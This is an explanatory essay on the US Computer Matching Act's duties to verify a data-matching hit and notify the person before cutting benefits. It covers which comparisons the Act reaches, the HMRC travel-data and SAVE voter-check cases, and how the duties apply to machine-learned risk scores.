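# Verification and notice duties for automated data matching, and how they apply to machine-learned scores

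## What data matching is and why a match is not proof

Data matching means using a computer to compare two sets of records and find people who appear in both, or whose details differ between them. Governments use it mainly to check who should be getting public money. A welfare office compares its list of recipients with the wages employers report. A student-loan agency looks for defaulters on the federal payroll, and a health program looks for doctors who billed twice for the same service. The people on the lists often don't know their records are being compared.

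The main American law on data matching is the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (the Matching Act). It bars an agency from cutting someone's benefit because of a match until the agency has independently checked the information, told the person what it found and given them time to reply.

### One match from start to finish

A woman might receive help with her rent that depends on her income. On her last form, she reported earning $600 a month. The housing agency stores that figure with her name, date of birth and Social Security number. A second agency keeps a file of the wages that employers report each quarter. The housing agency sends over its list of tenants, and a program searches the wage file for each tenant's Social Security number. For this woman, it finds an employer, an address and wages of $3,900 for January to March, compared with the $1,800 she reported for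 three months. The housing agency's staff have set the program to list everyone whose two figures differ by more than $500, so it lists her. Officials call this a match, a hit or a "raw hit".

Real agencies run matches very similar to this one. Natalie Ortiz's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the data exchanged in a match that ran from July 2021 to January 2023. The Department of Housing and Urban Development sent the Department of Health and Human Services roughly 9.9 million records with names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Health and Human Services sent back data from its wage file, including the employer's name and address, the amount of the wages and the quarter. The list has no field for the weeks in which the person worked. In the Matching Act's terms, Health and Human Services was the source agency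 because it disclosed the wage records, and Housing was the recipient agency because it received and used them.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, described the steps of a data match in *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986). Staff first put the two files into compatible formats. Early matches had shown that Social Security numbers were often wrong, so staff may also screen the numbers beforehand or require the first few letters of the surname to agree as well. After the program compares the files, the hits must be "verified manually" to establish whether both records concern the same person and whether there is cause to believe that the person committed fraud. This follow-up costs more than any other part of a match, so an agency short of staff is always tempted to skimp on it.

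### What can be wrong with a hit

The $3,900 may not be hers. A payroll clerk may have mistyped a digit, or another person may be working under her number. The figure may also be hers but out of date, because the employer has since corrected it or she has lost the job. Records can go out of date quickly. The Office of Management and Budget (1991), the White House office that oversees federal privacy law, drafted guidance on the quality of matching data that gave the hypothetical example of a file that is 99% accurate within a week of receipt, 95% within two weeks and 85% within three. It advised that if a source updates its data every quarter, an agency should probably not use data received in January for a decision in March.

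Timing causes a subtler error. She may have earned the whole $3,900 in March, in a new job, and reported January and February truthfully. Dividing the quarterly total by three gives $1,300 a month, which she did not earn in any of the three months.

A match can also turn up money that a recipient owns on paper but cannot use, such as savings held in trust for a funeral. Or it can turn up money that she can spend freely but that the program's rules don't count, in which case every record is right and she still owes nothing. The benefit file can also be wrong, if she reported her raise and nobody entered it.

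In 1982 Massachusetts compared its welfare recipients with bank records and identified about 600 people whose accounts appeared to exceed the program's limit. It sent about 160 of them notices ending their benefits. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that more than 110 of those notices were based on erroneous information, such as an inaccurate Social Security number or an account that held burial money in trust. In the burial cases the bank's figures were presumably correct, but the state drew the wrong conclusion from them.

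It is hard to say whether Massachusetts was typical. The office asked federal agencies what share of their hits they had verified as accurate, and the answers ran from 0.1 to 100 percent. The Commerce Department's inspector general compared 22,000 records to find employees who were collecting unemployment benefits, got 98 hits and verified about 10 percent of them. The Veterans Administration got 5,166 hits from about 15 million records and verified about 23 percent. The Department of Education, looking for current and former federal employees behind on their student loans, got 46,860 hits and reported verifying every one. The agencies had no figure for most matches. A low share does not prove that the remaining hits were false, since an agency may not have followed them up.

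Still, one would expect a wide spread. A lender's ledger more or less settles whether a borrower is behind on a loan, but whether someone was working and claiming benefits in the same week depends on dates, amounts and rules. The Office of Management and Budget drew a similar distinction in 1991. It called some data unambiguous, such as a cost-of-living increase of five percent for every recipient, and treated a person's earned income or number of dependents as less precise.

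Data matching still goes wrong despite better computers. In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began a first rollout of checks that matched its Child Benefit file with airline data to find claimants who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The 2024 pilot had also checked payroll tax records early on, which was sensible because a parent on a British payroll has probably not emigrated. HMRC dropped that step for the rollout. As a result, it suspended payments to many more eligible claimants, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*.

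The National Audit Office's full report, *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), counts 23,794 enquiries. HMRC confirmed ineligibility in 38% of the matches it investigated, compared with 54% in the pilot. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that more than 17,000 families wrongly lost payments, and that some of the travel records were airline bookings nobody had used. The 17,000 figure is somewhat higher than the auditors' percentage would suggest if it applied to every enquiry, so the two counts probably cover different groups. On either count, most of the families under suspicion had not been shown to be ineligible.

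### How the United States came to regulate matching

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency that had collected personal information for one purpose generally could not use it for another without the person's consent. The law made an exception for any "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. Most federal records were still on paper at the time, so Congress had little reason to think about comparing whole files.

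In November 1977 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, announced Project Match, the first major federal match. His department compared welfare rolls with federal payroll files in 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia, looking for government employees who were drawing welfare fraudulently. Some objections came from inside the government. The general counsel of the Civil Service Commission, which held personnel data Califano wanted, pointed out that the data had not been collected to detect welfare abuse. The counsel added that at such an early stage no "degree of probability" of a violation justified disclosing any particular person's record. The Commission released its tapes anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that by March 1978 the project had identified 7,100 possibly ineligible employees and had produced so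 much other information that officials could not adequately check whether it was valid.

The number of federal matches still nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984, by the office's estimate. In 1984 Congress ordered the states to set up income-checking systems for welfare, food stamps, Medicaid and unemployment benefits. The same law barred agencies from ending or reducing a benefit on the basis of those checks until they had taken steps to verify the information independently. The central duty of the Matching Act therefore predates it by a few years. People had much less protection outside those programs. The office concluded in 1986 that the new uses of computers had "eroded the protections of the Privacy Act of 1974". It also found that only 3 of the 37 agency units that ran matches had worked out the costs and benefits beforehand.

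Senators introduced a matching bill in 1986 and a revised one in 1987, and the Matching Act became law on October 18, 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* (2022) traces the Act to concerns in Congress that nobody knew how much matching the executive branch was doing and that people had too little protection when an agency acted against them on inaccurate information.

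Two years later Congress loosened the verification duty for some kinds of data, and a House committee explained the duty's purpose. In a passage that Ortiz reproduces, the committee wrote that people should not lose a right or a benefit merely because their name "was identified in a match as a 'raw hit.'" It added that nobody should presume information is right just because it came out of a computer. The committee wanted a person involved before a computer's output affected anyone's rights, and it wanted someone to take reasonable steps to ensure the information was accurate, complete and timely. An agency can easily do the first without the second, for example by having a clerk approve hits without reading them.

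### Rules, links and scores

The tenant's hit came from a hand-written rule that finds the same number in both files, subtracts one amount from the other, and lists any difference over $500. The input figures may be wrong, but anyone can read such a rule and redo the subtraction.

When two files share no reliable identifier, an agency can use a probabilistic link. The program measures how closely two records agree (for example, nearly the same surname, the same date of birth and a different street) and calculates how likely they are to belong to one person. The uncertainty is only about identity. Once a caseworker has established that the M. Gomes in the wage file is the Maria Gomez in the benefit file, her recorded wage is either right or wrong, like any other figure.

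Developers of a learned model use data, typically past cases whose outcome the agency already knows, to fit the rule that turns inputs into outputs, instead of writing the rule themselves. The model then gives each new case a risk score, an estimate of how likely the case is to be, for instance, an overpayment. Matched records may be among the inputs, but the score reflects how cases with similar features turned out. There may be no record that shows the person doing anything wrong.

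Agencies used a cruder method, called profiling, long before anyone applied machine learning to benefits. Officials worked out which characteristics tended to go with errors or offenses, then gave extra scrutiny to people who had them. A 1979 account of one federal benefit for people with low incomes lists earned income, home ownership, an age between 26 and 40, a recent separation and a bank account among the warning signs. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that such profiles are "merely probability statements" and will wrongly flag some people and miss others.

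Profiles could be useful. West Virginia used one to choose which cases to examine, and its error rates reportedly fell by 20 percent between 1973 and 1976. But 16 federal agencies told the office that they used profiling, and none could supply information on how it had developed or tested its profiles. At a Senate hearing in 1982, William Cohen, a senator from Maine, complained that profiles had led the government to stop disability payments with no human contact until the person appealed. Cohen said two-thirds of the appeals were succeeding. That rate is bad, although it can't be applied to everyone who lost payments, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

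An agency that uses scores flags each case that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more overpayments but also flags more people who owe nothing. A false positive is a flagged person who has done nothing wrong or who is owed the benefit. The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually of the kind the agency is looking for. Precision is the same share among flagged cases only, so HMRC's 38% is roughly the precision of its match. Precision can be lower than overall accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. When the base rate is low, a model can be right about the great majority of people and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

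Congress wrote the Matching Act's duties for records. The housing agency can call the employer and look at the payslips to check whether the $3,900 is correct and belongs to the right person and months. The tenant can dispute it with her own documents. Suppose the agency instead has a risk score of 0.8 for her. Neither her employer nor her payslips can confirm or refute that score. It may be sound for people like her, yet she may be among the one in five who owe nothing. What should an official then verify, and what evidence could she use to contest the score?

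## Which comparisons the US matching law covers

The Matching Act's duties apply only to a "matching program" as the amended *Privacy Act of 1974* defines it. That definition excludes many comparisons that a programmer would call data matching, and many uses of learned models. The Act sets conditions for matching that some other law already allows, as Ortiz explains, but doesn't itself authorize matching.

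### The definition

Most matching programs concern benefits. In these, an agency uses a computer to compare two or more automated systems of records, or one such system with "non-Federal records". The purpose of the comparison must be to establish or check that people qualify for a federal benefit program or comply with its rules, or to recover payments and overdue debts under the program. The definition also covers comparisons of federal personnel or payroll files with each other or with non-federal records.

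The Act's definitions narrow its coverage considerably. A system of records is a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. The records must be about an "individual", which the Act defines as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so someone on a student visa doesn't count. The comparison must be computerized, so checking two printouts by hand is not a matching program. A federal benefit program gives individuals cash or in-kind help in the form of payments, grants, loans or loan guarantees. A state can run the program with federal money, but a program that a state both runs and pays for does not qualify. The Act covers people who provide services under a program as well as those who receive them, so a match to find doctors who billed twice can qualify.

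The Office of Management and Budget divides the benefit definition into four elements, which are a computerized comparison, a covered category of people, a covered type of program and a covered purpose. Ortiz reports that all four must be present. The match that caught the tenant in the rent example has all of them. In a quite different matching program, which began in 2022, the Justice Department sends the Internal Revenue Service the names and Social Security numbers of people who owe the government money and gets back their mailing addresses so that it can find and sue them.

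Congress did not limit coverage of personnel and payroll matches by purpose. The budget office did, excluding matches for routine administration and including those meant to lead to discipline or some other adverse action. A Senate committee had worried that federal employees were "captives" of matching because agencies could get their files most easily.

For everyone else, coverage depends mostly on the purpose of the comparison. If an agency compares the same two files once to check benefits and again for another purpose, only the benefit check is a matching program.

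### A whole file or one applicant

In 1988 a House committee described two ways of matching. In "classic" matching, the computer compares all the records in one system with all the records in another. In front-end verification, a caseworker checks one applicant's details against another agency's database, usually before approving the application. For most of the Act's history, people have disagreed about whether it covers these single checks.

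The legislative history is mixed on whether the law covers checks on specific individuals. The budget office's 1979 guidance excluded them, and its 1982 revision kept the exclusion for checks done within a certain time. A 1986 Senate bill expressly named front-end verification. The later bills dropped the phrase, which might suggest that Congress meant to exclude such checks, but the Senate committee that reported the later bill wrote that checks on specific individuals to verify data "are subject to the bill".

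The budget office's 1989 guidance also supports coverage. It gives the example of a state employee who opens a federal database, enters an applicant's details from the state's automated records, compares the two and decides whether the applicant is eligible. The office counted this as a matching program even though it concerns one person. It thought a comparison using details given orally would usually count too, because the state would probably make a record of them.

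In January 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that agencies still interpreted the Act's scope differently. In a passage that Ortiz quotes, the auditors partly blamed the budget office, whose guidance gave examples of front-end programs but never specified whether database queries were subject to the Act. According to the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Combined Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security has held since at least 2013 that the Act applies only when an agency matches an entire system of records against another database.

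Agencies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading. Auditors noted in 2015 that agencies described the Act as a hindrance to detecting fraud. But a wrong answer to a single query harms an applicant as much as a wrong hit in a bulk match does, and under the narrow reading the Act protects only people affected by the bulk match.

### The SAVE voter checks

The argument about single checks reached a federal court in 2026, in a case about voters. The case concerned Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system Congress ordered in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how SAVE worked for nearly four decades. An agency generally asked about one person at a time and supplied an identifier such as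 an alien registration number. SAVE ordinarily couldn't verify the citizenship of someone born in the United States, because Homeland Security had no immigration records on that person.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered Homeland Security to give state and local officials a way to check voters' citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to make its records available for these checks. The two agencies signed an agreement on May 15 and launched a rebuilt SAVE a week later. District Judge Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, describes how it works. An election office uploads a spreadsheet of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, which searches its master file and returns true-or-false results for the number, name and birth date, along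 with a citizenship code. If the code suggests that a voter is not a citizen and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and staff may review the results.

The election office then sees "U.S. Citizen", some other status, or a request for more information. Homeland Security's template agreement directs the office to ask the voter for proof of citizenship unless the result is "U.S. Citizen".

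The citizenship code is the main weakness in the data. Immigrants often get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and they don't have to tell the Social Security Administration about the change until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit. A person who became a citizen years ago may still be listed as a noncitizen in the master file. The agency considers the data accurate for its own programs but acknowledges that they may be out of date for other uses. Homeland Security staff also warned in internal reviews in July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could lead to false results.

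Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* that by April 2026 states had run more than 60 million voter records through the new SAVE, which flagged about 21,000 people as potential noncitizens, or about one voter in 2,900. The low rate fits other evidence that few noncitizens register, but it doesn't show how many of the 21,000 were noncitizens. An investigation in Travis County, Texas, found that 25 percent of the people flagged there had already proved their citizenship, and Sooknanan notes that Texas did not dispute this. Precision in that county was therefore 75 percent at best, and lower if any of the others were citizens who had not yet proved it.

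Anthony Nel was among more than 2,700 people whom SAVE flagged when Texas checked its voter list. He was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager, when his parents naturalized. Texas sent him a letter telling him to prove his citizenship at the county election office, and the county removed him from the rolls when he didn't respond in time. He later renewed his passport, took it to the county and got his registration back. Joffe-Block reports that he voted in the Texas primary and runoff in the spring of 2026. Texas told the court that it never cancels a registration on a SAVE response alone, but in Nel's case the extra step was apparently the letter, which left the verification to him. Under the Matching Act, an agency that wanted to cut a benefit would have had to verify the information itself.

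The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. Their *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argued, among other things, that the government had unlawfully failed to comply with the rules for matching programs.

On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs and set aside the rebuilt system. She found that it violated both the Social Security Act, which makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential, and the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure. The Social Security Administration had collected the data to administer benefits and work authorization, and she found that checking voters was not a compatible use. The agencies had also published the required notices about five months after the launch, although the law gives the public at least 30 days to comment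 beforehand. She also held the overhaul arbitrary and capricious, partly because the agencies had ignored people who had no reason to think an old entry in their Social Security file could affect their vote.

None of this rests on the Matching Act. In a footnote, Sooknanan listed the claims to enforce it among those she did not need to address. Her opinion does describe the Act as background, including Congress's declaration that nothing in the 1988 law authorizes a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. That clause stops an agency from citing the Act as permission for such a project, but it does not make every comparison of federal files a matching program.

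The Department of Justice had argued that no matching agreement was necessary because voting is not cash or in-kind assistance under a federal benefit program, so a voter check lacks the purpose that the definition requires. This looks right. Losing a registration can be serious, but Congress wrote this part of the law for benefits.

SAVE also serves benefit programs, and for those programs the government relied on the narrow view of single checks. It argued that SAVE verifies names one by one even when an office uploads thousands at once, and that the uploaded form is not itself a system of records. It also said that agencies had sometimes signed matching agreements when it was unclear whether they had to, and that a court can compel an agency to act only where the duty is clear.

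The one-by-one argument is much weaker than the argument from purpose. The housing agency's program also checks its tenants one at a time, as does practically any program that compares two files, so on this reading the Act would cover almost nothing. The definition also includes comparisons between a federal system and non-federal records, and a state's own list of benefit recipients seems to count as non-federal records. If a state ran its whole food-assistance caseload through SAVE, the government's position would depend on the one-by-one argument. The June ruling left that question open too.

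The government's main defense of SAVE was a 1996 immigration law. It requires Homeland Security to answer state and local inquiries about citizenship and forbids officials to restrict the exchange of such information with the department, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. Sooknanan read the second part as a prohibition that grants no new power and saw no conflict with the Privacy Act. The government also warned that her order might clash with a settlement in Florida that requires Homeland Security to let states search SAVE by Social Security number. She answered that the plaintiffs had no say in settlements the government made elsewhere while their own case was pending.

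On September 4 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The majority objected that the government had raised its central arguments about the Social Security Act only after it lost, and had then ignored the district court's invitation to raise them in a motion. Even considering those arguments, the majority found that the government had not made a strong showing that it would win. Judge Katsas dissented and would have suspended the ruling. The panel ordered a faster schedule for the appeal.

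Three weeks later, on September 25, the Supreme Court granted the government a stay in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), which allows the rebuilt SAVE to operate while the appeal continues. The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter* (2026). The majority thought the plaintiffs probably had standing to sue but would probably lose. It reasoned that Congress, by forbidding interference with the flow of citizenship information to Homeland Security, "necessarily authorized" the department to request and receive that information. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that when a statute itself restricts disclosure, no official or agency is doing the restricting, but the majority called that distinction illusory.

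A stay rests on a prediction about who will win the appeal, which the D.C. Circuit still had to decide. The Supreme Court did not discuss the Matching Act. If its reading of the 1996 law prevails, that law might also override the Act's ban on disclosing records without a written agreement, as applied to citizenship information. The same reasoning extends less easily to the duties to verify a result and notify the person, because those duties govern what an agency does after it has the information.

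### What Congress left out

Congress exempted some comparisons that fit the Act's definition. One exception covers matches that produce statistics without names. Another covers matches for research, if nobody may use the data to make decisions about particular people. Under the research exception, the housing agency could link its tenant records to another agency's wage file to study which households tend to underreport income, but it could not use the linked file to pick out a tenant and cut her assistance.

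Matches for tax administration are exempt, and so are some used to intercept tax refunds to pay other debts. Some of these refund programs are exempt only if the budget office finds that their verification, notice and hearing requirements are substantially similar to those in a section of the Social Security Act. The people affected may therefore have much the same protection under another law.

The exception for criminal investigations applies only to an agency, or a part of one, whose main function is enforcing criminal law. The investigation must already have begun and must concern one or more named people, and the purpose of the match must be to gather evidence against them. The exception doesn't cover investigators who search a whole benefit file for suspects.

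In 2016, the Inspector General Empowerment Act removed from the definition any comparison that an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, performs as part of an authorized audit, investigation or other review. It also removed comparisons that an agency performs "in coordination with" its inspector general. Neither kind of comparison needs a named suspect to be exempt. For benefit recipients this may be the most important exception, because searching for improper payments is a large part of what inspectors general do.

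Congress's other exemptions include background checks for security clearances and certain Social Security matches. Lawmakers sometimes propose exempting a single program from the Act. For example, a House bill from the 2021–2022 Congress would have exempted an information-sharing system for disaster aid.

An exempt match is still subject to the rest of the Privacy Act. When an agency makes a decision about someone, it must keep the records it uses accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. But this general record-keeping standard does not require anyone to confirm a particular hit before acting on it.

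### Where learned models fall

Congress wrote the definition with files in mind, but some uses of a learned model easily fit it. For example, the housing agency might give a model its own tenant file and the wage file from Health and Human Services. Before the model can score a tenant, the software has to find her wages and join them to her tenant record. That step is a computerized comparison of two agencies' records to check compliance with a benefit program, even if a model then scores the joined record.

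A model that uses only the agency's own records is almost certainly outside the Act. It might score tenants on their reported income, household size and how often they send in forms late. If all of this comes from one system of records, there is no second system to compare. If it comes from several of the agency's own systems, the Act exempts the match unless its purpose is to take adverse action against federal personnel. An agency that ran a model over its payroll and attendance systems to find employees to discipline could therefore fall within the Act's definition.

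This reading comes directly from the text, so it is about as secure as any here. It also means the agency could cut a tenant's help because of a score without breaching the Matching Act. She would need to rely on other protections, such as the rules of her own program. State unemployment programs have separate federal rules of this kind.

If the agency buys address histories or estimates of household income from a commercial broker and feeds them to its model, the Act probably doesn't cover that comparison either, though this is a little less certain. The definition includes comparisons with "non-Federal records", but Congress defined a "non-Federal agency" as a state or local government or one of its agencies, and the budget office's guidance requires that such an agency, or its agent, maintain the non-federal records. Ortiz concludes that the Act does not apply to federal matches involving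 nongovernment parties and data. This seems to be the settled official view, although "non-Federal records" in ordinary English could include a broker's files.

Oddly, the Act requires the housing agency to verify the wages in a government file before acting on them, but not to verify a broker's guess at the same wages. The Act might still cover wage records that a company keeps on a state's behalf, since the company could count as the state's agent. And an agency can't avoid the Act by hiring a firm to compare two government files, because the definition of a recipient agency includes its contractors.

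The hardest case is a model whose inputs include the result of an earlier match. Suppose the housing agency's match showed that the tenant's quarterly wages were $2,100 higher than she reported. Nobody verified the discrepancy, but it stayed in her file. A year later, the agency's model uses it and forty other facts to give her a risk score of 0.8. The agency runs the model on its own records, so the exception for internal matches seems to apply.

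But the duty to verify applies to information that a matching program produced, and the $2,100 figure still came from one, even after a year in storage. The Office of Management and Budget stated in 2025 that a matching program includes the investigative follow-up and the final action, as well as the computer run. On that view, a decision to cut her help because of the score could be the last step of the original match. The law probably requires the agency to verify the $2,100 before it cuts her help.

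How far that reading goes would depend on how much the old hit raised the tenant's score. Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores above 0.7. If she would have scored 0.78 without the discrepancy, the agency can argue that it would have flagged her anyway and that nothing happened to her as a result of the match. If she would have scored 0.5, that argument fails. The definition has no test for the cases in between, and an agency that never reruns the model without the old hit won't know which case applies.

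The duty is weaker still if the agency uses old matches only to train the model. The developers might take several thousand past hits, label them all as overpayments and fit the model to them. Some of those hits would have been wrong, and the errors would affect the scores of tenants who had never appeared in any match. Such a tenant's file would contain no matched information to verify, so the Act would probably not protect her, even if the old errors caused her score.

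## Independent verification and notice before benefits are cut

The Matching Act's main protection for individuals is subsection (p) of the Privacy Act, which requires an agency to verify a hit, notify the person and wait for a reply before cutting a benefit. These are separate conditions, so meeting one carefully doesn't excuse the agency from the others.

Until an agency has met them all, it may not "suspend, terminate, reduce, or make a final denial of" assistance, or take "other adverse action" against the person. The rule applies to the agency that supplied the records, the agency that received them, and any state or local agency in the program. Because Congress included the word "suspend", an American agency can't do what HMRC did in its child benefit checks and pause payments while it investigates a match. Applicants have less protection because Congress barred only a final denial,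 so an agency can apparently leave an application undecided while it checks, leaving the applicant without the money.

### Verifying the money in a joint account

Suppose a disabled man receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for elderly, blind and disabled people with little money. Since 1989 the program has allowed a single person no more than $2,000 in countable savings. He has $300 in his own account. His name is also on his mother's savings account so that he can pay her bills if she goes into the hospital. The Social Security Administration, which runs SSI, takes part in a matching program that finds his Social Security number on her account. The match shows $9,000 in the account throughout last year.

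Before the agency can use the hit against him, it has to investigate and confirm the "specific information" on which it would base the cut. If that information concerns money, Congress requires the agency to confirm the amount, whether he "actually has or had access to" the money for his own use, and when he had it.

The amount is the easiest to verify. SSI counts what a person owns at the start of each month, so a caseworker asks the bank for the balance on those dates. The bank replies that the balance stayed close to $9,000 all year.

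It is harder to determine whether he had access to the money for his own use. As a joint owner, he could legally withdraw all of it, but the deposits are his mother's pension, and the withdrawals pay for her rent and prescriptions. To find out whose money it is, the caseworker has to read the statements and ask both of them how they use the account.

Under Social Security's regulations, if only one owner of a joint account receives SSI, the agency presumes that all the money belongs to that person. He can rebut the presumption with statements from himself and his mother, with records of the deposits and withdrawals, and by taking his name off the account. The presumption reasonably guards against people who keep their savings in a relative's name, and it makes the recipient responsible for producing the evidence. It probably doesn't satisfy the Matching Act by itself, because an official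 who relied only on the presumption would have learned almost nothing beyond the hit.

As for the period, the bank's records show that his mother added his name on September 20. Even if the money were his, he would have been over the limit only at the start of October, November and December.

The bank's figure of $9,000 is accurate, but the amount the agency demands depends on these details. Suppose his benefit is $900 a month. A person over the savings limit is ineligible for the whole month's payment, so an agency that accepted the match without checking it would decide that it had overpaid him for twelve months and demand $10,800. If it corrected only the period, it would demand $2,700. If it also established whose money it was, it would demand nothing.

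Congress did not define "independently". Asking the source agency to look up the same entry again can't be enough, since a wrong entry would come back unchanged. Agencies seem to have understood the word this way early on. They objected that they had no separate source for some data, which would not have mattered if rechecking the same file had counted.

The original Act was also more explicit about who had to verify. The 1988 text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 04-90* (1989), required "an officer or employee" of the agency to do it. Since 1990 the law has required only that "the agency" do it. The House committee that reported the change still wanted human involvement, but an agency that automated the check could point out that the text no longer mentions a person.

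### The notice and the wait

If the caseworker gets the amount and the dates right but relies on the presumption about ownership, the agency will wrongly conclude that the man was over the limit for three months. It must then send him a notice that contains "a statement of its findings" and tells him he can contest them.

In its 1991 proposed guidance, the Office of Management and Budget wrote that an agency must disclose the information it has, not merely that it has information suggesting ineligibility. If the letter said only that the recipient appeared to have too much in savings, he might think of his own $300 and assume that the agency had confused him with someone else. If the letter names the bank, the $9,000 and the three months, he can see that it refers to his mother's account, and he knows which papers to send.

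If a statute or regulation gives people in the program a set time to respond, the agency must then wait that long. Otherwise, it must wait 30 days from the date it mails the notice or hands it over, so time in the mail counts toward the 30 days.

The Social Security Administration (1994) was more generous in its standard letters for SSI, starting the 30 days on the day after the recipient got the letter. Its preprinted form gave recipients ten days to appeal if they wanted to keep getting the same check, but the agency told staff to change this to 30 days in computer-match cases.

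The Matching Act gives the man a chance to contest the findings but doesn't require the agency to keep paying him until the dispute is decided. Whether his payments continue depends on SSI's own rules. He has 60 days to appeal, and under the standard letters his check stays the same if he appeals within the first 30, although he might have to repay the money if he loses. He can ask for a review of his file, an informal meeting with the person who will decide, or a formal conference, where the agency can compel witnesses to attend and he can question them. His mother's statement and a few months of bank records should be enough for the agency to withdraw its finding, with no break in his payments.

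Congress allowed one emergency exception, under which an agency may act immediately if it determines that waiting out the notice period could harm or significantly threaten public health or safety. Savings of $9,000 would hardly qualify, but a match suggesting that a clinic was billing for treatment by someone with no medical license might.

It is less clear whether the emergency exception also lets an agency skip verification. In the 1988 text, the exception lifted only the duties to notify and wait, which had their own paragraph. In 1990 Congress moved verification into that paragraph, and the exception now covers everything the paragraph prohibits. Read literally, it lets an agency act on an unverified match when public safety is in danger. But the danger must still arise "during any notice period", so Congress was probably thinking only of the delay.

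### General warnings that data may be matched

The written agreement for each matching program must also include procedures for a much more general notice, telling people that the government may check their information through matching. Benefit applicants and recipients get this notice when they apply and periodically afterwards, as do federal employees and applicants for federal jobs.

Ortiz says the budget office's guidance divides these warnings into direct and constructive notice. Direct notice reaches the person, usually as a sentence on an application form. For doctors and other service providers, it should appear on the form they use to claim payment. The office advised agencies to repeat the warning whenever people renew their applications and to send it with the benefit. Constructive notice means publication in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, where almost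 no recipient will see it. The office accepted that agencies might have to rely on constructive notice in emergencies, or when the match is meant to find someone whose address they don't have.

The man in the example probably signed a form with such a sentence on it years ago. The form may have encouraged him to answer carefully, but it gave him nothing to contest, because the agency had not yet found anything. It therefore doesn't count as the notice the agency owes him before cutting his benefits. His mother may have had no warning at all, although the record describes her savings, because she never applied for SSI and the Act doesn't require individual notice to the other owner of an account.

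### The constitutional background

The idea that an agency must hear from people before it cuts their benefits is older than the Matching Act. The Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave recipients seven days to ask a higher official to review a decision to end their aid, but they could make their case only in writing and could have a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

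The Court held that this was too late. Someone who is eligible may have nothing to live on during the dispute, which makes it harder to fight. The city had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and a hearing before the cut at which recipients could speak, present evidence and question the witnesses against them. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that many recipients lacked the education to argue effectively in writing. The city objected to the cost of paying people until their hearings, since some would turn out to be ineligible and unable to repay. The majority acknowledged this cost but thought the recipient's interest outweighed it.

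Six years later the Court limited the principle in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability insurance, which workers earn through payroll taxes regardless of financial need. Officials collected reports from his doctors, then wrote to tell him that his disability seemed to have ended, explain why and invite him to respond. He disputed their account in writing, but they ended his benefits before any hearing.

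The Court ruled that Eldridge had received due process. It told judges to weigh the government's interest, including the expense of extra procedure, against what a person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce wrong decisions, and how much another safeguard would help. The Court reasoned that Eldridge's benefit did not depend on need, that the evidence was mostly medical reports that doctors could assess on paper, and that he would get back pay if he won later. It ruled this way even though a decision after a hearing could take more than a year. In dissent, Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture in the meantime.

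The joint-account case is much closer to *Goldberg*. SSI is for people with almost nothing, and an official may need to talk to the people involved to understand the family arrangement that determines whose money is in the account. The man should therefore get his hearing before the cut, as SSI rules allow if he appeals in time.

The Matching Act requires an agency to investigate a hit itself, even if the recipient never asks for a hearing. The Court did not impose that duty in either case. The due process cases concern the person's chance to answer, and an agency could satisfy much of *Goldberg* by presenting an unverified hit at a hearing and letting the recipient rebut it. But due process doesn't depend on the Act's definition of a matching program, so it also covers decisions that the Act leaves out.

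### The complaint about cost and the 1990 exception

Agencies found the new procedure slow and expensive almost immediately. According to the Office of Management and Budget, the 30-day wait made agencies overpay some people, because they had to keep paying them after finding them ineligible. Food stamps, Medicaid and the main cash welfare program already had procedures for contesting a cut, and these had arguably been working well. But the 1988 text required an agency to wait 30 days or the period set by the program, whichever was longer.

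Verification caused different problems. A state that received Social Security benefit figures from the Social Security Administration could not check them independently, because that agency is the only authority on what it pays. The Department of Veterans Affairs relied on the Department of Defense for data on who qualified for certain education benefits. The budget office warned that requiring staff to examine the underlying paper record at Defense before acting in each case would jeopardize this exchange.

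These complaints were fair, and Congress addressed them in November 1990. It let programs that had their own response period use that period, even if it was shorter than 30 days. It also let an agency's Data Integrity Board, the senior officials who approve its matching programs, waive verification of each case. To do so, the board must find that the information is limited to who the person is and what benefits the source agency pays them under a federal program, and that there is "a high degree of confidence" that it is accurate. When a federal agency supplies records to a state, the federal agency's board decides.

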